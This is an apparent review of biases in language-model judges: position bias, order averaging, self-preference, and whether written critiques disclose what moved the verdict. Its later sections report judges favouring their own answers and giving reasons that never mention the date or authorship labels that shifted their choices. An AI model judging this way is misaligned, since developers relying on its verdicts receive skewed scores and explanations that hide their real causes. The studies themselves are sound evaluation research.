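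Position bias often varies between comparisons. A judge might rely on position only when it can't otherwise decide, or favour the first answer on one kind of task and the second on another. The model also assumes that the judge has only two options, so it doesn't hold when the judge can declare a tie.

The assumption is especially doubtful after a critique. Suppose the critique written in one order gives log-odds of 12 for X and the critique written in the other order gives −10. The formula gives q = 1, or a probability of 0.73. But both verdicts were practically certain, and the difference between 12 and 10 may reflect how firmly each critique's conclusion was worded more than any difference between the answers.

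### Averaging the two orders

Order averaging means judging a pair in both orders and combining the results. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used it to label training data with Google's PaLM 2 models. They read the probabilities of the verdict tokens "1" and "2" in each order and averaged the two distributions. They then trained a reward model on the averaged probabilities, so a label could be 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other.

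For the pair above, this average is (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 from the log-odds. With only two orders, both methods pick the same winner. The average probability of X is above 0.5 exactly when X's probability in one order exceeds Y's in the other, and in that case the two log-odds also have a positive sum.

But the strength of the preference can differ a lot. With the same q of 0.49 and a position effect of 3, the judge would give X a probability of 0.97 when it comes first and 0.08 when it comes second. The average is about 0.52, so a developer who trains on it would treat the pair as nearly even. An average near 0.5 can mean that the answers are close or that the judge is badly biased. Keeping both probabilities lets the developer tell these cases apart.

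### Combining the orders before or after the verdict

Many developers never see probabilities, so they combine the parsed verdicts and record a tie if the two disagree. Wang and colleagues compared this method with averaging the two distributions and then taking the most probable verdict. The judge could choose either answer or a tie. The table gives accuracy in percent, with half a point for a tie.

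| Judge | Verdict | RewardBench, verdicts combined | RewardBench, distributions combined | MT-Bench, verdicts combined | MT-Bench, distributions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 89.3 | 90.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | After critique | 88.1 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | 52.4 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After critique | 56.7 | 73.1 | 57.5 | 78.1 |

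Averaging the distributions raises Llama-3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench by 20.6 points. When the model's two verdicts contradict each other, averaging gives the win to the answer it preferred more strongly, which is usually the better one. Since a tie already earns half a point, a gain this large means the first method left at least about 40% of the pairs as ties. GPT-4o gains much less, probably because its two verdicts seldom disagree.

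Declaring a winner when verdicts contradict each other raised the squared error of Llama-3.1-8B after critiques from 0.240 to 0.265 on RewardBench, because a wrong winner is penalised more than a tie. Using the mean of the combined distribution avoids most of this penalty, with an accuracy of 73.2% and a squared error of 0.222. A developer who needs only a winner can take the most probable verdict, but one who uses the result as a training label should probably keep the mean.

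Whether order averaging seems to help also depends on how a benchmark scores ties. When the verdicts from the two orders contradict each other and one answer is better, one of the verdicts is right. Judging in a single random order would get half of these pairs right on average, so scoring them as ties worth half a point leaves expected accuracy unchanged. If ties score zero, accuracy falls by half the flip rate.

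Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to Shi's paper of the same main title, scored a tie as wrong whenever the label named a winner. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, turning disagreements into ties lowered the accuracy of all five judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 80.0% to 78.5%. On MT-Bench, where people could also declare ties, doing so raised the judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

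Soumik nevertheless calls position bias negligible in current models, citing 50 pairs of identical answers on which none of the five judges favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But these judges could answer "tie", which is the obvious response to two copies of the same text. That test can't detect a bias that appears only when the judge has to choose between different answers. GPT-4o's 11-point loss on LLMBar suggests such a bias, since it requires the verdict to change with the order on at least about 11% of the pairs. Soumik distinguishes this "position sensitivity" from position bias, but it causes the same problem for someone relying on the verdict.

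### How much the bias varies

Lee and colleagues found that position bias varied widely across three sizes of PaLM 2. After writing a critique, the largest model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs of summaries, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the two smaller ones chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Correcting for a preference for the first answer would therefore have made the smaller models worse. The summaries were also fairly easy to tell apart, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence.

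Small models can still be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself half the time, or two thirds of the time if it could also choose a tie. Llama's rate is above both, so its contradictions can't all be random.

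Chance is harder to rule out when verdicts disagree less often between the two orders. If a judge gives X a probability of 0.6 in both orders, it has no position bias, but two sampled verdicts will still disagree 48% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore ran part of their data three times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 1, and recorded how often the most common verdict appeared, which they call repetition stability. A judge that flipped a coin between two options would average 0.75 over three runs, so scores above 0.85 are less impressive than they sound.

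A more useful baseline is the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree. With three runs and two options, it equals twice the difference between 1 and the stability score. The table shows this rate and the flip rate for six of the 15 judges on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Disagreement on rerunning the same prompt | Disagreement after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% |
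| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 38% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's flips come from the order of the answers. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, swapping the answers changed the verdict only slightly more often than rerunning the prompt, so most of its flips could be random. The first column uses only 96 pairs per judge, and all of these models are old. Because Shi and colleagues used the original MT-Bench prompt, the judges presumably explained their choice before giving it.

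The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly balanced on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.01, but it leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, with a preference fairness of 0.22. Claude 3 Haiku gave contradictory judgments on 77% of the DevBench pairs, almost always in favour of the second answer. The length of the question and the answers made little difference.

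Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between the answers matters much more. Judges were more consistent when one model won most of its comparisons with the baseline than when the two were close, as the constant-effect model predicts. But the measurement exaggerates this relationship, because they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted every contradictory pair as a tie. If half the pairs are contradictory, the win rate can't be above 75% or below 25%, however different the answers are. Using human quality labels to measure the gap would give a cleaner test.

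### The same judge with and without a critique

These figures don't show whether a critique reduces or increases position bias. Finding out requires testing the same judge on the same pairs with and without a critique. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair, they measured how far the judge's preference shifted when the order changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). They then averaged the squared shifts, which gives large shifts more weight. The table shows the results on RewardBench.

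| Judge | Format | Mean gap, after critique | Mean gap, direct | Mean squared gap, after critique | Mean squared gap, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scores in one reply | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | Ranking | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scores in one reply | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ranking | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |

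Wang and colleagues made 20 such comparisons, counting those on other scales and on MT-Bench. Direct judgments had the smaller squared gap in all 20, but the smaller mean gap in only 13. So critiques consistently produced more extreme position effects, but not always larger ones on average.

The difference is clearest in GPT-4o's rankings, where the mean gap is the same with or without a critique. After a critique, the mean squared gap is almost as large as the mean gap, which can happen only if nearly every gap is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o's preference therefore hardly moved on most pairs and reversed completely on about 8%. In the direct rankings, at most 3.7% of pairs can have reversed completely, and the rest of the movement came from smaller shifts.

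Reasoning had the opposite effect when GPT-4o ranked a whole list of answers. Comparing the answers in pairs first slightly weakened the correlation between an answer's place in the prompt and its place in the ranking, from 0.118 to 0.092 on one dataset, but it also made the ranking less accurate.

Jayarao and colleagues counted flips instead of gaps, and in their test thinking roughly halved the flip rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Almost all of the benefit came from some kinds of question:

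| RewardBench category | Flip rate without thinking | Flip rate with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chat Hard | 27.2% | 20.0% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 3.6% |

The flip rate drops most in mathematics and code, where thinking also improved accuracy the most. The two results are connected because the judge is wrong in one of the two orders on every flipped pair, so a judge with few errors can't have many flips. Qwen3 got 22.9% of its reasoning judgments wrong without thinking and 3.9% wrong with it, and flips account for about half of the errors in both cases. Thinking seems to have made the judge better at the task in general, rather than specifically reducing the errors that came from position. On the difficult chat pairs, flips made up a larger share of the errors with thinking than without it. These shares are rough because the flip rates come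 from a sample of 1,000 examples and the accuracy figures come from the full benchmark.

Wang and colleagues collected one short critique for each answer order, from models that are now old. Jayarao and colleagues tested position bias in one small model. They sampled its verdicts but did not measure how often a rerun would change them. These results may not hold for a large reasoning model of 2026.

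Soumik's results suggest that the kind of critique also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders, 32.8% ended as ties with a minimal prompt and 12.5% with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer contradictions between the orders, but some of it could also come from the judge itself declaring fewer ties. Both prompts called for reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test judging without a critique.

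### Removing the bias or arguing for it

A critique can remove position bias by giving the judge a stronger reason to prefer one answer. In the train example, a judge that responds at once may favour whichever answer comes first. If it works out beforehand that the journey takes 85 minutes, only one answer matches, in either order. The judge may still tend to favour the first answer, but its preference for the matching answer is now too strong for that to matter. This explanation fits the large improvement on Qwen3's reasoning pairs.

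When no calculation settles the question, the critique may start from a preference created by the order of the answers. If its first sentence praises the first answer, the judge writes the rest as a continuation of text that already favours that answer, and within a few sentences the verdict is nearly certain. After the answers are swapped, the same process can produce an equally confident critique in favour of the other one. Lee and colleagues measured their flip rates after the judge had written critiques, so writing a critique doesn't guarantee that the bias disappears.

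A critique can also change the measured bias without changing the judge's underlying tendency. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge gives the first one a probability of 0.71 in a direct verdict. Now suppose that 71% of its critiques favour the first answer and end in a probability of 0.99 for it, while the other 29% end in 0.01. On average the judge still favours the first answer with a probability of about 0.71, but the measurements look very different:

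| Measurement | Direct verdict | One sampled critique per order |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, taking the most probable verdict | 100% | 59% |
| Mean gap between the orders | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Mean squared gap | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The critique seems to have reduced position bias when measured by the flip rate, but increased it when measured by the two gaps. Results such as those of Wang and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues can therefore conflict partly because they measure different things. To compare the tendencies themselves, a developer would have to sample several critiques in each order, average the probabilities within each order, and then compare the two averages.

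The developer could also test where the bias enters by inserting a critique written with X first into a prompt that shows Y first, after adjusting any mention of "the first answer" or its label. If the verdict still follows the critique, the order isn't changing the outcome at the final step, and any remaining bias entered while the judge was writing the critique. If the verdict moves to Y, position still affects the verdict token despite the critique.

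## Self-preference in direct verdicts and after critiques

Judge models often compare their own answers with another model's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference in the usual way, as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. By that definition, a strong model that rightly picks its own better answers would count as biased. A stricter definition counts only preference beyond what the quality of the answers warrants. Measuring it requires an independent check on quality, such as a human rating, an answer key or a program that tests code.

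### Telling bias from better answers

With such labels, a developer can check whether the judge recognises a better answer equally often when it wrote the answer and when another model did:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer | its own is better) − P(judge picks the other answer | the other is better)

Suppose two judges each compare their own answers with a rival model's on 200 questions.

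| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where its own answer is better | 150 | 60 |
| Of these, it picks its own | 135 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| Pairs where the rival's answer is better | 50 | 140 |
| Of these, it picks the rival's | 45 (90%) | 91 (65%) |
| Raw win rate it gives itself | 70% | 53% |
| Self-preference | 0 points | 30 points |

The strong judge looks more biased in the raw win rates, but it wrongly favors its own answers as often as it wrongly favors the other model's. The weak judge gives its own answers only 53% of the wins, but they should have received 30%.

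A simpler correction subtracts the deserved win rate from the raw one. It gives 23 points for the weak judge and −5 for the strong one. The −5 comes from ordinary errors, not from the strong judge underrating itself. The strong judge deserves to win most pairs, so a 10% error rate turns more wins into losses than losses into wins.

The first measure has a weakness too. When the rival's answer is better, the judge has often failed to solve the problem itself, so it will also find it hard to tell which answer is right. The weak judge's 95% and 65% could therefore come entirely from a lack of ability rather than favouritism.

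### Recognition of its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, without author names. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the model had written. The researchers read the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and averaged them over both orders of the summaries.

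GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, but they pointed out that the preference scores for each pair of models added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 gave itself 0.7 against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gave itself 0.6 against GPT-4, the two scores couldn't both be right. But unequal error rates can produce the same result. Suppose a weak model deserves to win 30% of pairs and misjudges 40% of them, while its rival misjudges 10%. Even without favouritism, the weak model picks itself in 46% of pairs and the rival picks itself in 66%, which add up to 112%.

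They also admit the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. To rule out the reverse explanation, that fine-tuning had improved the summaries, they checked whether judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to the originals. The average preference was 0.46, slightly in favour of the originals. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, and these models fit the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

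Position bias may explain part of the correlation. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order changed, so averaging over both orders pulled its recognition and preference scores towards 0.5. Any training that makes a model's choices depend more on the text could move both scores away from 0.5, although this wouldn't explain why they moved in the same direction.

### Familiar wording, family and shared mistakes

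A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1 / n) × (sum of ln p(token i | earlier text) for i = 1 to n))

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. A model that writes by picking probable tokens produces text that has low perplexity when that same model scores it.

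Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model and human evaluations of the same outputs. The models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and Takahashi conclude that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar. But their evidence is a correlation, and familiar text may differ in other ways, such as being plainer or more conventional.

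The two explanations are hard to separate by changing the text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that after two words of an answer were replaced with synonyms, judges recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to choose those answers when they were wrong. This fits the recognition account, but an unexpected synonym can also raise perplexity.

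The familiarity account also predicts that judges will prefer models from their own family, which often share training data and style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that never score their own outputs, so any favouritism has to be towards other models in their family. It records the probability each judge assigns to the tokens of each answer, then measures how much the estimated family preference changes after controlling for that probability. If familiarity explains the preference, most of it should disappear.

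Shared mistakes are another possible cause. If a model calculates the train journey as 1 hour 35 minutes and makes the same mistake when it judges, it will prefer its own wrong answer. It would also prefer an answer from another source with the same mistake.

### A regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate self-preference from scores instead of pairwise choices. Some judges are more generous than others, and some respond more strongly to differences in quality. Their linear regression separates these habits from favouritism:

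judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + dimension effect + error

The self-bias term applies only when a judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores a relative's. The dimension effect accounts for differences between the six qualities in the rubric, such as completeness, conciseness and logical correctness. If a judge has a self-bias of 0.02, the statistical model predicts that the judge will score its own answer 0.02 higher than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.

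Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged the resulting 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators also scored each answer on each quality. The judge models were prompted to write an explanation before giving a score, so their scores are scores after a critique.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models, particularly for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

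The biases were small, but they could decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o came first. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the difference of 0.02 between these two models was about as large as the self-bias.

The regression assumes that, apart from self-bias, judges have the same systematic preferences as people. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do and also writes long answers, its preference for length will look like self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a control for length, and the estimates hardly changed. A preference for a certain tone or layout that the judge also uses could still look like self-bias.

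The model also has no term for answers that all judges overrate. If every judge scored GPT-4o's answers more highly than people did, GPT-4o's own overrating of them would count as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly address this by replacing the human scores with those of judges from a different family, and get similar results.

The human scores are also noisy. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but most answers received high marks, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. A measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. When reference scores miss real differences in quality, a strong model's better answers can show up as favouritism in the regression. All nine judges are now old models. The study also has no direct-verdict condition, so it can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced the bias.

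### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with a right answer avoid some of these problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, giving direct verdicts on each pair of answers in both orders.

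Much of the self-preference was justified. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When exactly one answer was right and the model chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then looked only at pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. Their "harmful self-preference propensity" is the share of these pairs in which the judge still picks its own answer. Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, and stronger models generally had higher rates. The 86% is imprecise because such a strong model makes few mistakes, so few pairs qualify. It is an average over seven opponents, and against five of them the rate was exactly 100%.

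A high rate doesn't show that authorship matters, since the judge may be equally attracted to other models' wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

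excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Averaged over both orders, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 a probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33%, almost 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. They report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and that half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The results varied widely between judges. The average reduction on MATH500 was almost 99%, but judges with a negative excess offset others, such as Qwen2.5-72B, that still clearly favoured themselves.

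Their results also show that shared mistakes don't fully explain self-preference. In one check, they used only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own. If the judge favoured its answer only because it believed that result, the excess should have vanished. It did for most judges, but across the three datasets it was still about 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B.

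The most surprising result came from the retest of Panickssery and colleagues' summaries, in which GPT-5 decided which summary was better. GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a probability of 47% to 49%, but gave the worse summaries from other models that replaced them 67% to 70%. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. However, the replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. They may have been better than GPT-4's summaries even when GPT-5 ranked both below the same reference summary, so this comparison may overcorrect.

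*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence against a special effect of authorship. Models judging their own answers immediately after writing them accepted them about as often as the same models did when acting as outside judges that could see the reasoning behind an answer. Seeing the reasoning had a large effect on acceptance rates, and having also written it apparently added little.

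Other evidence suggests that judges still favor their own outputs when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges for yes-or-no verdicts on requirements that a program could check. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to over 30%.

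### Whether reasoning reduces it

Chen and colleagues also tested five of their judges with reasoning. In one condition, the same model reasoned step by step before its verdict. In another, they used a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from a similar base model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge picked its own wrong answer over a right one with direct verdicts, short reasoning and long reasoning.

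| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 → 22.8 → 15.3 | 48.1 → 41.2 → 40.2 | 65.4 → 21.1 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 → 21.2 → 17.6 | 73.4 → 68.5 → 61.9 | 44.1 → 34.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 19.3 → 17.0 | 63.6 → 40.4 → 33.1 | 47.7 → 32.7 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 → 27.0 → 24.0 | 68.4 → 63.3 → 53.1 | 53.6 → 41.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 → 56.2 → 34.6 | 76.0 → 57.1 → 55.9 | 50.2 → 30.1 → 5.4 |

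Every figure falls with short reasoning and falls further with long reasoning. The drop is smallest on knowledge questions, where the average over the five judges goes from 66% to 54% and then 49%. On code, it goes from 52% to 32% and then 11%. This resembles the general pattern for accuracy.

The comparison between direct verdicts and short reasoning is cleaner because the judge and its answers stay the same. The long-reasoning judges are different models that made different mistakes, so some of the further drop may have causes other than the length of the reasoning. Ties also affect these figures. Chen and colleagues record a tie if the judge picks a different answer when the order of the answers is swapped. A tie doesn't count as the judge choosing its own answer, so a judge that contradicts itself more often could appear less self-favouring.

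Even a real drop wouldn't show that reasoning reduces favouritism. The other answer is right in each of these pairs, so a judge that gets better at mathematics will choose its own wrong answer less often. It may also choose other models' wrong answers less often, by the same amount.

Roytburg and colleagues' control can separate the two effects. The next table shows the excess in percentage points for the same five judges, for direct verdicts and after short reasoning.

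| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

On knowledge questions, the excess fell for all five judges, and on code it fell for four. On mathematics it rose for three, including both smaller Qwen models. A written check should help most on mathematics, so reasoning may have helped these judges reject other models' mistakes more than their own. A judge that reworks a problem can repeat the error in its original answer and take the matching result as confirmation.

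Roytburg and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as inconsistent and mention a rise in self-preference on MMLU. That rise appears in the raw probabilities for four of the five judges, but not in the excess. The two conditions are hard to compare because the samples differ so much. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B's result covers 24 wrong answers when it judges directly and 102 when it reasons first.

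Chen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to subjective tasks, partly because such tasks often contain facts that a judge can check, but they tested only problems with right answers. When a judge compares two equally accurate travel blog posts, it has no error to find, and it may only use its reasoning to explain why it likes the familiar style.

### What the critique leaves out

Suppose a judge model compares its own blog post with another model's post about the same trip. Its own post opens with a short summary, uses headings and ends with practical tips, while the other is a continuous story. Human readers like both equally. The judge's critique praises its own post for being "clear, well organised and useful", and a reader who checks the post will find that the praise is accurate.

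The bias can enter through the choice of features and the weight given to each. The judge could have praised the other post's voice and detail just as accurately. As with position bias, the critique may build on a preference the judge already had.

Familiarity is unlikely to appear in the critique. Perplexity, which measures it, depends on both the text and the model reading it, and the judge never receives it as a number it could report. The judge is prompted to choose the better answer, and critiques in the training data explain such choices by clarity or accuracy, not by how predictable the words were. A judge can also favour familiar text without identifying the text as its own, in which case it can't report authorship as a reason.

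Order averaging can't remove self-preference either, because the bias favors the judge's own answer in both positions. Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to the log-odds of its own answer, on top of the quality preference q and the position effect s. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels s but leaves q + b. If the answers are equally good (q = 0), with b = 0.6 and s = 0.9, the judge prefers its own answer with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.43 when it comes second. The average log-odds are 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65 for its own answer.

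Averaging over many critiques has the same limitation, because a preference for familiar text is likely to bias most of them the same way.

### Using other judges and hiding the style

The most direct remedy is to use a judge that didn't write any of the answers. It should also come from a different model family, given the family bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. This is harder when a benchmark compares models from every major developer, since any strong judge will then belong to the same family as one of them.

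A panel of judges dilutes self-preference. If one of three judges adds 0.06 to its own model's score and the others are neutral, the average rises by 0.02. Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points, and even a third of that could change the order of closely matched models. Including every competing model on the panel doesn't solve the problem, because some favour themselves more than others.

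With enough human scores, a developer can estimate a judge's self-bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. The correction applies only to outputs similar to those used for the estimate. In their data, most judges showed more self-bias on answers to open-ended questions than on summaries, so one correction wouldn't suit both.

Hiding the style does not require human scores. Replacing two words is easy but leaves the structure and most of the wording intact. Having a third model rewrite both answers would remove more of the style, but it could introduce errors, or favour the judge's family if the third model belongs to it. There may also be less bias to remove than the original experiment suggested. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment's reading comprehension test with their control, only one of three judges, Llama-4-Scout, still showed self-preference,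 at 6.5 points.

Another option is to ask the judge to review its own verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bias in an earlier verdict. A general request to consider any systematic bias worked almost as well as naming the exact bias. The researchers also worried that the model might simply endorse its own decision, so they presented the verdict either as its own or as someone else's. The change in attribution shifted accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that the model has little tendency to favour its own earlier verdict, but a judge could still favour an answer it wrote.

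## Whether the critique names what moved the verdict

A judge model may prefer a blog post it wrote because the wording is familiar, and its critique can praise the post accurately without mentioning that familiarity. Familiarity is hard to test because a researcher can't remove it without changing the text. A cue, which is irrelevant information added for a test, is easier to manipulate. For example, the researcher can tell the judge that one answer dates from 1950, then move that label to the other answer. If the verdict changes, the label affected it, and the researcher can check whether the critique mentions the label.

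### Two routes to the verdict

A cue can affect the verdict token directly or by changing what the judge writes in its critique.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to why bread rises. Both explain that yeast gives off gas, and neither mentions gluten, which traps the gas. At first, the judge describes both answers as clear but incomplete and gives B a probability of 0.50. A researcher then adds the sentence "Answer A was written in 1950." The judge now chooses B, writing that answer A has some old-fashioned phrasing and fails to explain the role of gluten, while answer B is clear and easy to follow.

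Every statement in that critique is true, and the critique helped to cause the verdict. But answer B also leaves out gluten. The label led the judge to look for faults in only one answer, and the critique presents the result as an ordinary difference in quality.

The researcher can measure both routes by inserting each critique into each prompt and reading the probability of B:

| | Critique written without the label | Critique written with the label |
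|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the label | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Prompt with the label | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The direct effect adds the label but keeps the old critique. The indirect effect changes the critique but leaves the label out of the prompt:

direct effect = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08

indirect effect = 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38

The total effect is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. The two effects needn't add up to the total, because the label makes less difference once the critique already favours B. These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies to models that reason about multiple-choice questions.

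Most of the label's influence in this example passes through the critique, so the judge would pass a test of whether it uses its critique. The critique is still unfaithful, because it doesn't mention the label that shaped it. When the judge gives its verdict first, the label's indirect effect through the critique is zero, since the critique doesn't exist yet.

### False labels on explanations and stories

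In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers and gave the pairs to six judges. They took 100 pairs from ELI5, a set of long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The labels described when an answer was written, whether its author was a human or a language model, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

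The judges saw each pair of answers twice, in the same order but with the labels swapped, so position bias can't explain a consistent shift towards one label. Marioriyad and colleagues then checked whether the judge's short written reason referred to the label.

With date labels on ELI5, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 percentage points towards the answer marked 2025, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. Llama 3 70B shifted by 37 points and also never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points but mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and Gemma 3 27B shifted by 37 points and mentioned it in 46%.

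The judges' reasons mentioned the labels less often for stories. For LitBench, the table gives the shift in percentage points towards the newer, human or educated author, followed by the percentage of reasons that mention the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or model: shift | Human or model: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
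| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The judges' reasons mention the label about 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench, averaged over all labels and judges. Gemma and Qwen account for more than 90% of the mentions on ELI5, so the ELI5 average is a poor estimate of how often the other four judges mention the label.

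A mention also doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict. On ELI5, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma did so in 25% of its reasons, and its verdicts shifted by 0 points. Gender labels shifted no judge's verdicts by more than 6 points in either direction, and none of the reasons mentioned them.

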